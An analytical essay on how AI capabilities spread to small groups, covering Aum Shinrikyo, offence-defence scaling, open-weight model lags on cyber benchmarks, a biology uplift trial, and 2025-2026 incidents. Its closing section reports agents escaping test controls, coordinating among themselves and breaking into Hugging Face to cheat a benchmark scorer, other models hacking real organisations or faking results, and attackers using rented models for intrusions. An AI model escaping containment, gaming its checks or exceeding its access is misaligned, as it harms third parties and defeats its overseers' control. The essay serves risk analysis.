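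The cult had much more money than most violent groups and was willing to spend millions of dollars on its weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and then done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a physician. But the programme failed completely. Between 1990 and 1993 the cult released large amounts of material in and around Tokyo, and as far as anyone knows no one fell ill. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never obtained a dangerous form of either organism it tried to use, and that it would probably have failed at a later stage if it had.

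The chemical programme was more successful. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that Danzig explained why at the launch of the study: growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel, whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. Cult members attacked the city of Matsumoto with the nerve agent sarin in 1994, and the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror* counts eight people killed in the first attack, and thirteen killed and more than 5,000 sent to hospital in the second. The cult had hoped to kill far more people, and the usual explanation for why it didn't is its crude way of spreading the sarin.

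Many of Aum's problems were organisational. Danzig and colleagues found that the leadership kept the weapons work to itself, which protected the secret but left the work short of skilled people. The strict hierarchy made programmes easy to start and fund but hard to assess honestly. For example, the cult sprayed one product around Tokyo even though the mice it was tested on had stayed healthy. The cult also pursued other ideas, including machines to cause earthquakes and a plan to prospect for uranium in Australia.

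The police did surprisingly little. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings. Officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Even this weak policing had some effect. In 1990 officers arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, without knowing that the cult was building chemical weapons facilities on the land. The arrests made the cult expect a raid, so it dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. Bleek also thinks it avoided ordering bacteria from legitimate collections because investigators might trace the purchase. That worry about being traced pushed the cult towards methods that didn't work.

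A capable AI system might have eased Aum's shortage of skills by providing specialist advice without Aum having to recruit experts who might later betray the conspiracy. Uplift trials can test how far such advice can replace practice at a laboratory bench. AI would have helped less with Aum's failure to heed the results of its own tests on mice.

Aum is one strange case, so it offers only limited reassurance. The group kept trying after repeated failures, and each crime made it harder for members to leave. Danzig and colleagues compare the risk from such groups to Russian roulette, with many chambers empty and some loaded. As in the 20-step example, a group that usually fails may eventually succeed if it can keep trying.

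### Offence and defence as both sides invest more

Aum attacked a society that was hardly defending itself. If attackers and defenders both get better tools, the result depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how much a defender must spend to offset an attacker's spending. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled ground invasions and cyberattacks in "How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?" (2019). In their models, growing investment by both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

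In a ground war, two very small armies leave most of a border empty, and the attacker can walk through a gap. As both armies grow, the defender can eventually cover the whole border. Software is similar because a program contains a limited number of flaws.

Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each have the same probability *q* of finding any given one. The attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, so the attacker's chance of success is 1 − (1 − *q*(1 − *q*))<sup>20</sup>.

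| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker finds one the defender missed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

Both sides improve equally from each row to the next, but the attacker's prospects first get much better and then much worse. AI that multiplied everyone's ability to search for flaws could therefore make heavily studied software safer and obscure, neglected software more dangerous. The defender also benefits only after finding nearly all the flaws, and a company that keeps adding code will keep introducing new ones.

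Attack and defence may draw on different abilities. Fogelson and colleagues note that one model might be slightly better at discovering vulnerabilities, which could help attackers, while another is better at writing patches or detecting intruders. So knowing that a capability will spread to small developers is not enough to tell which side will gain from it.

### Where a better-equipped leader can protect others

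A leader with better AI than the attackers can avoid the dangerous middle rows of the table. In the same example, if the defender finds each flaw with 99 percent probability and the attacker with 10 percent, the attacker has only a 2 percent chance of finding at least one flaw the defender missed, compared with 85 percent when both sides find each flaw with 10 percent probability. One good search can also protect everyone who uses the program, since the maker can send them all the repair at almost no extra cost.

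The protection has to keep improving. If attackers later reach 99 percent too, their chance returns to 18 percent unless the defender has reached 99.9 percent.

A software repair also has to reach the systems that need it. A phone may install an update overnight, but a hospital scanner or a water plant's control system can run for years on software that its owner won't risk interrupting or its maker no longer supports. Publishing a repair can even help attackers before customers install it, because comparing the old and new versions shows them where the flaw was. The leading developer's technical superiority then matters less than how quickly the slowest customers update.

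Biology is the harder case, and Pilz and colleagues were less hopeful about it. Vaccinating people takes longer than updating software. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days after the virus's genome was published in January 2020, but American regulators authorised it only in December, after trials in tens of thousands of volunteers. Better AI could shorten the design stage, which was already short, and perhaps some of the later stages. Manufacturers would still have to equip factories, and billions of people would still need to receive the vaccine, while the disease spread by itself.

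Some biological defences avoid this problem because they do not depend on knowing the disease in advance. Cleaner indoor air and stocks of protective equipment, for example, would help against many airborne infections. Another approach is to make the attacker's materials harder to get. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored firms could supply synthetic DNA as a service, so that nobody could buy a machine to make it. Governments would have to do most of this, though, and a leader in AI has no special advantage in building ventilation systems or licensing laboratories.

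### Adaptation buffers and resilience

How well society can protect itself from a dangerous capability depends on how much time it has before the capability spreads. In "Nonproliferation is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse" (2025), Helen Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. She thinks that trying to stop the spread altogether would require increasingly intrusive controls as training gets cheaper, and that society would do better to expect the spread and use the buffer to prepare.

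The idea makes the length of the leader's head start a practical concern for everyone else. Fogelson and colleagues cite research finding that cheaper open-weight models have often matched expensive proprietary ones in less than a year. That is enough time to repair a widely used program, and may be enough to train hospital staff to recognise a new kind of fraud, but it is too short to replace a country's medical equipment or build vaccine factories. Work on these slower defences therefore has to begin before the capability appears, based on a forecast that may be wrong.

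A buffer also helps only if somebody notices it has started. A developer might fail to test for a dangerous ability, or find it in an internal model and say nothing. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to set up ways for the largest developers to share their findings, and to require those developers to evaluate the risks of wider access. They are also more willing than Toner to restrict the spread of capabilities that heavily favour the attacker. This seems right when one successful attack could kill millions and the defence takes a decade to build, because even a few extra years would be valuable.

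Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on resilience, a society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, than on restricting access to AI. In "AI as Normal Technology" they argue that restriction concentrates power in a few organisations and creates single points of failure. They also doubt that developers can build safety into the model itself in many cases. A model that writes a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a marketing campaign from a fraud. The defence belongs at the mail server, which receives ten thousand copies and is much better placed to detect the fraud.

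In the many-actors example, restriction and resilience reduce risk equally. Cutting the number of capable groups from 10,000 to 100 lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe to 1 percent, and so does making each group's success a hundred times less likely. A tenfold improvement in both has the same effect, which suggests doing some of each. Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply is that restriction can undermine resilience. If restrictions keep a good model away from hospitals and small software firms as well as criminals, fewer groups can attack but each attack is more likely to work.

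Their case is strongest for harms that society can survive and learn from, such as fraud and most cyberattacks. It is much weaker for Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom", where society may not survive the first successful attack. Nobody has shown that AI will make such an attack moderately easy, so much of this disagreement is about facts that are not yet known.

### The worst, the average or the best system

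If many developers eventually reach roughly the frontier level, safety will depend on a population of AI systems. Fogelson and colleagues ask whether the least aligned system, the average one or the best aligned one matters. If one misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe, the spread of capable models is alarming. But if well-aligned systems defend collectively, the average matters and wide access may make everyone safer.

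That question is about the systems' own alignment, but it also applies to the people who run them. Suppose 10,000 groups have equally capable systems and ten of the groups mean harm. If a single group could start a pandemic, even one harmful group is too many, and the good intentions of the other 9,990 offer little protection. For fraud or routine cyberattacks, the defenders' far greater numbers should limit most of the damage. For flaws in shared software, the best system may matter most, since one group that finds a flaw first and reports it can protect everyone who installs the fix.

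If a single developer dominates, the worst, average and best systems are all the same one. There would then be no rogue small group at the frontier, but there would also be no equally capable defenders to make a coup by the leader harder.

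## Benchmarks and controlled tests of the gap

The adaptation buffer that Toner describes lasts about as long as open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones, whose weights stay with the developer. Several organisations have measured this lag since 2025. Their estimates range from three to ten months, partly because they test different skills and count the months differently.

### How far behind open-weight models are

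The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it found that the best open-weight models were on average three months behind the best closed ones, or about 7 points on the index. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, put the average gap since January 2026 at four months and 8 points.

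Individual models' scores illustrate what goes into such an average. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI scores it at 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scores 153.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scores 158.2. A single comparison means little because these scores are uncertain. Kimi K2.6's could be as high as 159 and GPT-5.5's as low as 155.

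Hacking has had more attention than any other single skill. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February. In simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. That put it four months behind on the short tasks and almost seven on the long ones. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

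A later estimate from Epoch AI is near the top of AISI's new range. Epoch AI built a separate cyber index from about fifteen hacking benchmarks, which mostly test whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on that index, matches the score the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a very different skill, judging from photographs how far someone has got in assembling IKEA furniture.

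| Measured by | Subject | Date of result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | General index | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | July 2026 | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

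The lag between countries has varied more. Every model at the frontier of the general index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the difference comes from timing. AISI matched GLM-5.2 with closed models released before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. It warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps. The longer lag that Barry found may mean that the jumps are hard for open-weight developers to repeat, although he used different tests.

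The size of the gap also depends on how it is measured. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scores 51 on an index by the company Artificial Analysis, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By the time GLM-5.2 reached it, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag correctly measures how long ago the leading models were at GLM-5.2's level, but it doesn't predict when a model as good as Claude Fable 5 will be free to download.

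Epoch AI's figures show a similar mismatch. The best score on the general index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, an 8-point gap would take about seven months to close, but the measured lag is four months. A likely reason is that an open-weight model's score stays the same until its developer releases the next one, while closed models keep improving.

*How far behind are open models?* separates a backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one. DeepSeek's R1 crossed one threshold 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview. That measurement is clean, but it is unclear whether it describes the gap when o1-preview appeared or when R1 did. Nobody can measure the lag behind today's best model until a follower matches it. The averages therefore leave out levels that no follower has reached, so if catching up has become harder, they will show it late.

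According to the same post, the first model to cross a threshold may have done so partly by luck. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances to cross early by luck, which makes the lag look longer. Public tests can make the lag look shorter, because a follower can train specifically for them.

Individuals can also lag further behind the frontier than the best open-weight models do, since the largest of these models need far more memory than a home computer has. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. A company with a few servers may therefore be several months ahead of a hobbyist who downloads from the same website.

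### A steady lag can hide a growing gap

A lag in months does not show how much more the leader can do. If a measure of capability, such as the length of task a model can finish (its task horizon), doubles every *D* months, a leader *L* months ahead is 2<sup>*L*/*D*</sup> times as capable by that measure.

| Lag | Doubling every 8 months | Every 7 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
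| 4 months | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 10 months | 2.4 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 5.7 |

If the length of tasks AI can finish doubles every seven months, a developer with a six-month lead can finish tasks 1.8 times as long as its follower can. If the length doubles every four months, the same six-month lead gives a factor of 2.8. To keep the factor at 1.8, the follower would have to cut its lag to about three and a half months.

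In hacking, the lag between leader and follower may have shrunk by almost a third while the capability gap grew slightly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes two AISI estimates of the doubling time for the length of hacking tasks AI can complete: 8 months as of November 2025, and 4.7 months as of February 2026. With a doubling time of 8 months and a lag of 8 months, the middle of AISI's range for 2025, the leader can complete tasks twice as long as the follower can. With a doubling time of 4.7 months and a lag of 5.5 months, the middle of the newer range, the leader's tasks are 2.25 times as long. This is only a rough check, because the two doubling times are successive estimates of overlapping periods and come from different tests than the lags do.

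For a hospital that needs six months to replace its software, the lag in months matters, and a shorter lag is worse however fast the frontier moves. In a contest between the leader and the follower, the factor separating them matters more.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Averages over many tasks cannot show whether a follower is slightly worse at everything or unable to do certain things. AISI's simulated attack on a company network, "The Last Ones", is more useful for this. It has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

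Closed models improved quickly on this test. *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, an unofficial summary of AISI's results from March 2026, reports that the best model 18 months earlier completed fewer than two steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps, or 15.6 with extended running time, and its best single run reached step 22. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish.

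The best open-weight models were still stopping part-way in July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gives these results:

| Model | Average step reached | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 11 | none reported |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 17 | 1 of 10 |
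| Strongest US models (closed) | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

By July, four closed models that anyone could buy access to had finished the attack at least once. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

Kimi K3 came out in July, three months after AISI reported the first complete run by a closed model. The lag was therefore about three months if the threshold is finishing once, but no open-weight model in these tests finished most of the time. Ten runs are too few for a precise comparison, since one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. The large difference in the average step reached is better evidence that the closed models were ahead.

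A small difference in skill could produce this result. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to succeed at 98.9 percent of steps to finish 70 percent of its runs, and at 93.1 percent to finish 10 percent of them. On a test of single steps, the two models would be only about six percentage points apart. This probably explains part of why GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind on long attacks but four months behind on short tasks.

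GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, which suggests a particular obstacle rather than random failures. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked a skill at that point or lost track of a long plan. AISI also treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

Cheap models might make up for such failures by trying more often, depending on why they fail. AISI estimates that a full-length run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. For $10,000, a group could make about 118 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 or 8,400 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Extra runs would help a model that finishes one run in ten by luck, but not one that always gets stuck at the same step.

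Using more computation on each attempt can change results more than switching to a newer model. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could complete half of the hacking tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours. When researchers re-ran its failures with a limit of 10 million tokens, the figure rose to 10.5 hours. At the reported doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress, while the open-weight model GLM-5 was only 5.7 months behind. Some of the gain may come from giving the model another try. Even so, a trailing developer with ample computing power could sometimes outperform a customer of the leading developer who can afford only short runs.

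There is some evidence against a wide gap on long attacks. The Russian news report *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* (the-geek.ru) describes two tests that the company Vals ran on simulated corporate networks. A DeepSeek model completed 73 percent of the tasks on average, and Daybreak, a restricted OpenAI model for security work, completed 81 percent. By a similar partial-credit measure, Kimi K3 would get 53 percent on AISI's 32 steps and the strongest US models 89 percent, so the two testers seem to disagree. The models in the Vals tests followed multi-step instructions, which may have spared DeepSeek some of the planning.

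Scores that give partial credit can also hide a threshold. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. But UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, which is running code of the attacker's choice, while the strongest models reached it on about 20 of the 41 flaws. This is the clearest sign in these tests that the strongest models give attackers a new option, at least attackers who rely on the model alone. An expert using Kimi K3 might be able to supply the missing steps.

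### A harder network

A test with a maximum score is a poor measure of the differences between models once several of them can finish it. AISI therefore spent five months building Zero Energy, a better-defended network with no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

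AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models solved this cybersecurity simulation in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* puts the results at 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done best on the 32-step attack in July, failed every time. The success rate rose from zero to 100 percent between two generations of one company's models. The underlying skill may have improved much more gradually, but a customer with the older model could not have got the result in these conditions.

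Almost any small group could afford this option. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost per successful run of $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. However, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which are on in the public versions. As long as those safeguards hold and no open-weight model can do the same, OpenAI decides who has the option.

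The result has weaknesses. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, and AISI had to turn off a standard Windows protection. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. AISI has published results only for OpenAI's models, so nobody can yet say how far behind other developers are on this test.

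### Followers that start from a published repair

A developer that trails the leader may not need to match the leader's skill if it can use the leader's discoveries, which published security fixes reveal. In a test that Epoch AI published on 29 October 2026, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 per release.

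Finding an unknown flaw is presumably much harder than exploiting one that already has a fix. A leading model that finds hundreds of flaws could therefore help weaker attackers during the time between the fixes becoming public and users installing them. GLM-5.3's lag of six or seven months on the cyber index gives no protection during that time. Software makers can shorten it by publishing a fix and delivering the update at the same time, whatever the capability gap.

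### Novices in a biology laboratory

These tests all measure what a model does by itself. For biological weapons, it is more important to know how much a model helps a person do the physical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the Internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

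Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rate they saw in the Internet group, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

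Other measures favoured the AI group a little. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. More people in the AI group also completed each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis after seeing that the main comparison was too weak, so it deserves less trust than a planned one.

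The participants' experience suggests why the benefit was small. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for skills that people learn by watching. The models often gave wrong answers about which materials to choose, and a novice could not easily spot the errors. Participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells.

The trial compares AI with no AI, so it does not directly measure a gap between developers. Together with the lags, it still gives some idea of what small groups gained a few months later. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released with open weights in January 2026, scores 148.2 on Epoch AI's general index. Three of the models that participants could use from the start score lower: o3 (147.3), Gemini 2.5 Pro (146.7) and Claude Opus 4 (143.4). If ability in biology tracks the general index, anyone who downloaded Kimi K2.5 in early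 2026 got roughly the same modest help that Hong and colleagues measured.

Later models or more skilled users could exceed their result, and the researchers say it may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. But they provided the laboratory and materials, which a real group would have to obtain, so in that respect the work was easier than it would be outside the trial.

### Equal models, unequal computing

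Estimates of training compute give a first impression of how unequally developers share another component of AI power, computing capacity. Epoch AI lists these for four models with similar scores, though it marks the figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative:

| Model | Release | Training compute (operations) | General index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (closed) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 147.4 |
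| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open-weight) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 scores slightly higher than Grok 4, which came out six and a half months earlier and used about 86 times as much compute. This is an example of the access effect, and it shows that a developer can be only months behind in model quality despite having far less computing capacity.

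Suppose that xAI, which makes Grok, and Moonshot ran the same model, and that their computing capacity differed by the same ratio as those two training runs. If Moonshot could run 100 copies, xAI could run 8,600. The earlier search for a security hole would take Moonshot 200 hours and xAI a little over two. A training run is a poor guide to total capacity, though, because it can last weeks or months and a company can rent computers for it. The real ratio could be much smaller or larger.

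Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the record for compute at a single data centre has doubled every seven months. By Sytsma's figures, a data centre takes at least 15 months to build. If the trend continues, a follower that starts copying the record site on the day it opens will finish with less than a quarter of the compute of the new record holder. Copying a model takes minutes once its weights are released, so a leader's advantage in compute may last longer than its advantage in models.

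According to figures Segal cites for May 2025, the United States had five times China's share of the computing performance in AI clusters. Even if a Chinese developer had matched the best American model that month, American owners together could have run about five times as many copies as Chinese owners could. But the American clusters belong to many rival companies, which do not act as one unless the government makes them.

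### What the tests leave out

No human or AI team defended AISI's simulated networks. The 32-step attack had no penalty for setting off alarms, and Zero Energy had automatic protection but nobody to respond to alerts. Suppose each of the 32 steps had a 5 percent chance of alerting a defender who would then end the attack. Only 19 percent of otherwise successful attacks would go undetected, so a model that finishes 70 percent of its runs without a defender would finish about 14 percent with one, and a model that finishes 10 percent would finish about 2 percent. An active defence would thus make both models less dangerous without changing the ratio between their success rates, unless the better model were also better at hiding. According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the Zero Energy result did not show that a model could evade a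 capable security team.

The comparison between open and closed models also differs somewhat from what real attackers face, because AISI and its American partner switch off the closed models' safeguards. The results therefore describe what the developer or a trusted partner could do. An ordinary customer gets a version that refuses many requests, whereas DeepSeek V4-Pro refused only occasionally in AISI's tests and usually complied when asked again.

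Unreleased models make the true gap larger than the measured one. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before release and an open-weight model matches it four months after release, the developer has had a seven-month lead. Followers also have unreleased models, but a small group that depends on downloads has none. However, AISI says its tests probably slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

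Benchmarks are least informative about relations between states, because they don't measure whether the weaker side can refuse a demand or retaliate. China could be seven months behind the United States on every index and still have missile submarines that no American model can find. A country without nuclear weapons could have an equally good model and still be unable to refuse another government's demands if that government could switch off the computers the model runs on.

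## Incidents of 2025 and 2026, by who caused them

In 2025 and 2026, AI systems broke into real organisations' networks as well as AISI's simulated ones. In some cases an attacker had told them to, and in others a developer had lost control of its own test. These cases show what actors of different sizes have done with AI, but they include only incidents that someone noticed and reported.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

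Hugging Face runs a website where developers share open-weight models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several of its models on a hacking benchmark, with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models escaped the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and reached credentials and some internal data.

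The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files within five days. About 700 took part in the attack.

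Many of the agents had a task that was impossible because of an error in the benchmark. They looked for ways to cheat the automatic scorer and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They expected it to check how they had reached their answers, but OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

The number of agents contributed a good deal. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. Some experiments required one agent to risk failing its own task so that the others could learn from the result, which makes no sense for an agent working alone. Having more agents also helps with any search, and because these agents shared what they found, one discovery was enough for all of them. However, METR couldn't establish how difficult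 the milestones were, and the agents never found the general method of cheating they were looking for.

Internal access mattered too. The main model in the attack was one OpenAI used only for research. CyberScoop, a security news site, quotes OpenAI describing it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, but trained for persistence and for working with other agents. Only a few employees used it, and it was not available to rent or download. But its advantage seems to have come from its training rather than its size, so other developers may be able to copy that advantage. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* warns that attackers may also start using groups of agents.

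A small group with ten copies of a good model might therefore have had an agent misbehave, but it probably would not have had an incident like this one. It would also have struggled to find out what had happened. METR's investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing on OpenAI's models, much of it to analyse records too long for people to read.

Hugging Face's defence is a rare case in which a weaker model was more useful than a stronger one. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, says the company first tried a commercial frontier model, whose safety restrictions got in the way, and then succeeded with an open-weight Chinese model. A company that relies on a rented model may be unable to use it in an emergency. CEPA also concludes that AI defence matches AI offence when no such restrictions interfere, but this case does not support that conclusion. The agents had been running code on Hugging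 Face's servers for about two days before the company cut them off on 13 July, and many of their runs had already ended on 12 July for reasons METR could not determine.

### Accidents at other developers

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency reported that the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model, and that Mythos 5 had made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Axios reports that Meta also said its models had hacked real systems in pre-release tests.

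Opus 4.7 is weaker than Mythos 5, so such an accident doesn't require a developer's best model. A small company can misconfigure a test as easily as a large one. But large developers regularly test the hacking ability of strong models, including unreleased ones, and often do so without the usual safeguards. With that much testing, even a low error rate produces some accidents.

These three companies' disclosures are part of a longer list. According to The Decoder, METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of a test environment or faked results. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* (2026) mentions that OpenAI moved in October to train its frontier models offline after agents in security tests had again tried to escape.

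### Attackers who rented a model

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into only a few of them. Anthropic had noticed the campaign in September and closed the group's accounts. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, from exploring networks to sorting stolen data, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

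Security researchers disputed how much this proved. Anthropic had not published the technical traces others needed to check its account or look for the same intruders. The attackers also used mostly ordinary hacking tools, which raised doubts about how much Claude had added. Anthropic said that Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, so people had to check its results. The figure of 80 to 90 percent is a share of tasks, and the remaining tasks may have been the hardest.

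The hacking didn't require a state. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. A state can choose targets for political reasons and has analysts who can use stolen secrets, but both attackers rented Anthropic's models.

By the following summer, anyone could download a model that was probably good enough for such a campaign, since GLM-5.2 matched a Claude model released two months after Anthropic discovered the spying. If the group had used a downloaded model, Anthropic would have had no account to close and no records from which to reconstruct the campaign.

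Later reports suggest that such attacks have grown. Hindustan Times' *The internet is under attack, and we have very few answers* reports Microsoft's warning that a Chinese group, Storm-0940, was using AI to automate attacks on hundreds of organisations. It also reports that hackers used AI agents against 16 banks and investment companies in Korea. The article has an alarmed tone and doesn't say which models the attackers used or how they got them.

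### The October 2026 vulnerabilities

Five serious security problems became public between 16 and 23 October 2026, in what people soon called "Black October". The security company Hacktron followed up on each in *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* (2026).

| Problem | Repair or block | Known attacks two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Two flaws in PHP, together called PHP2Shell | 21 October | Very many attempts, 25 machines taken over |
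| A flaw in Brotli, Google's compression software | 21 October | The US government reported exploitation, with few public details |
| Four flaws in Plex, a home media server | Early August | Attackers installed cryptocurrency miners |
| A flaw in GitLab, which stores companies' code | 21 October | None reported |
| Eight compromised keys at eMudhra, which vouches for websites' identity | 17 October | None confirmed |

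The most serious case involved flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites. Defenders were the first to find a way to exploit them. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) explains that the PHP Foundation had known about the underlying weakness since 2024 but had not found a way to exploit or fix it. Researchers at the security firm Calif, using GPT-5.6 Sol through an OpenAI programme, had a working attack within about two weeks. The security company Wiz independently found the same flaws using GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

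This looks like a new option, since a Wiz researcher told WIRED that no attacker could have used the bug before, "at least, not a human one" (quoted in The Vanguard USA). But Ryan Austin, who found the flaws at Calif, said he had used no special models and only tools that other people could get, according to OKDIARIO's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje* (2026). He also warned that no model finds every bug with simple prompts. The result seems to have needed both a frontier model and a skilled person, and a much smaller company than OpenAI could supply the skilled person.

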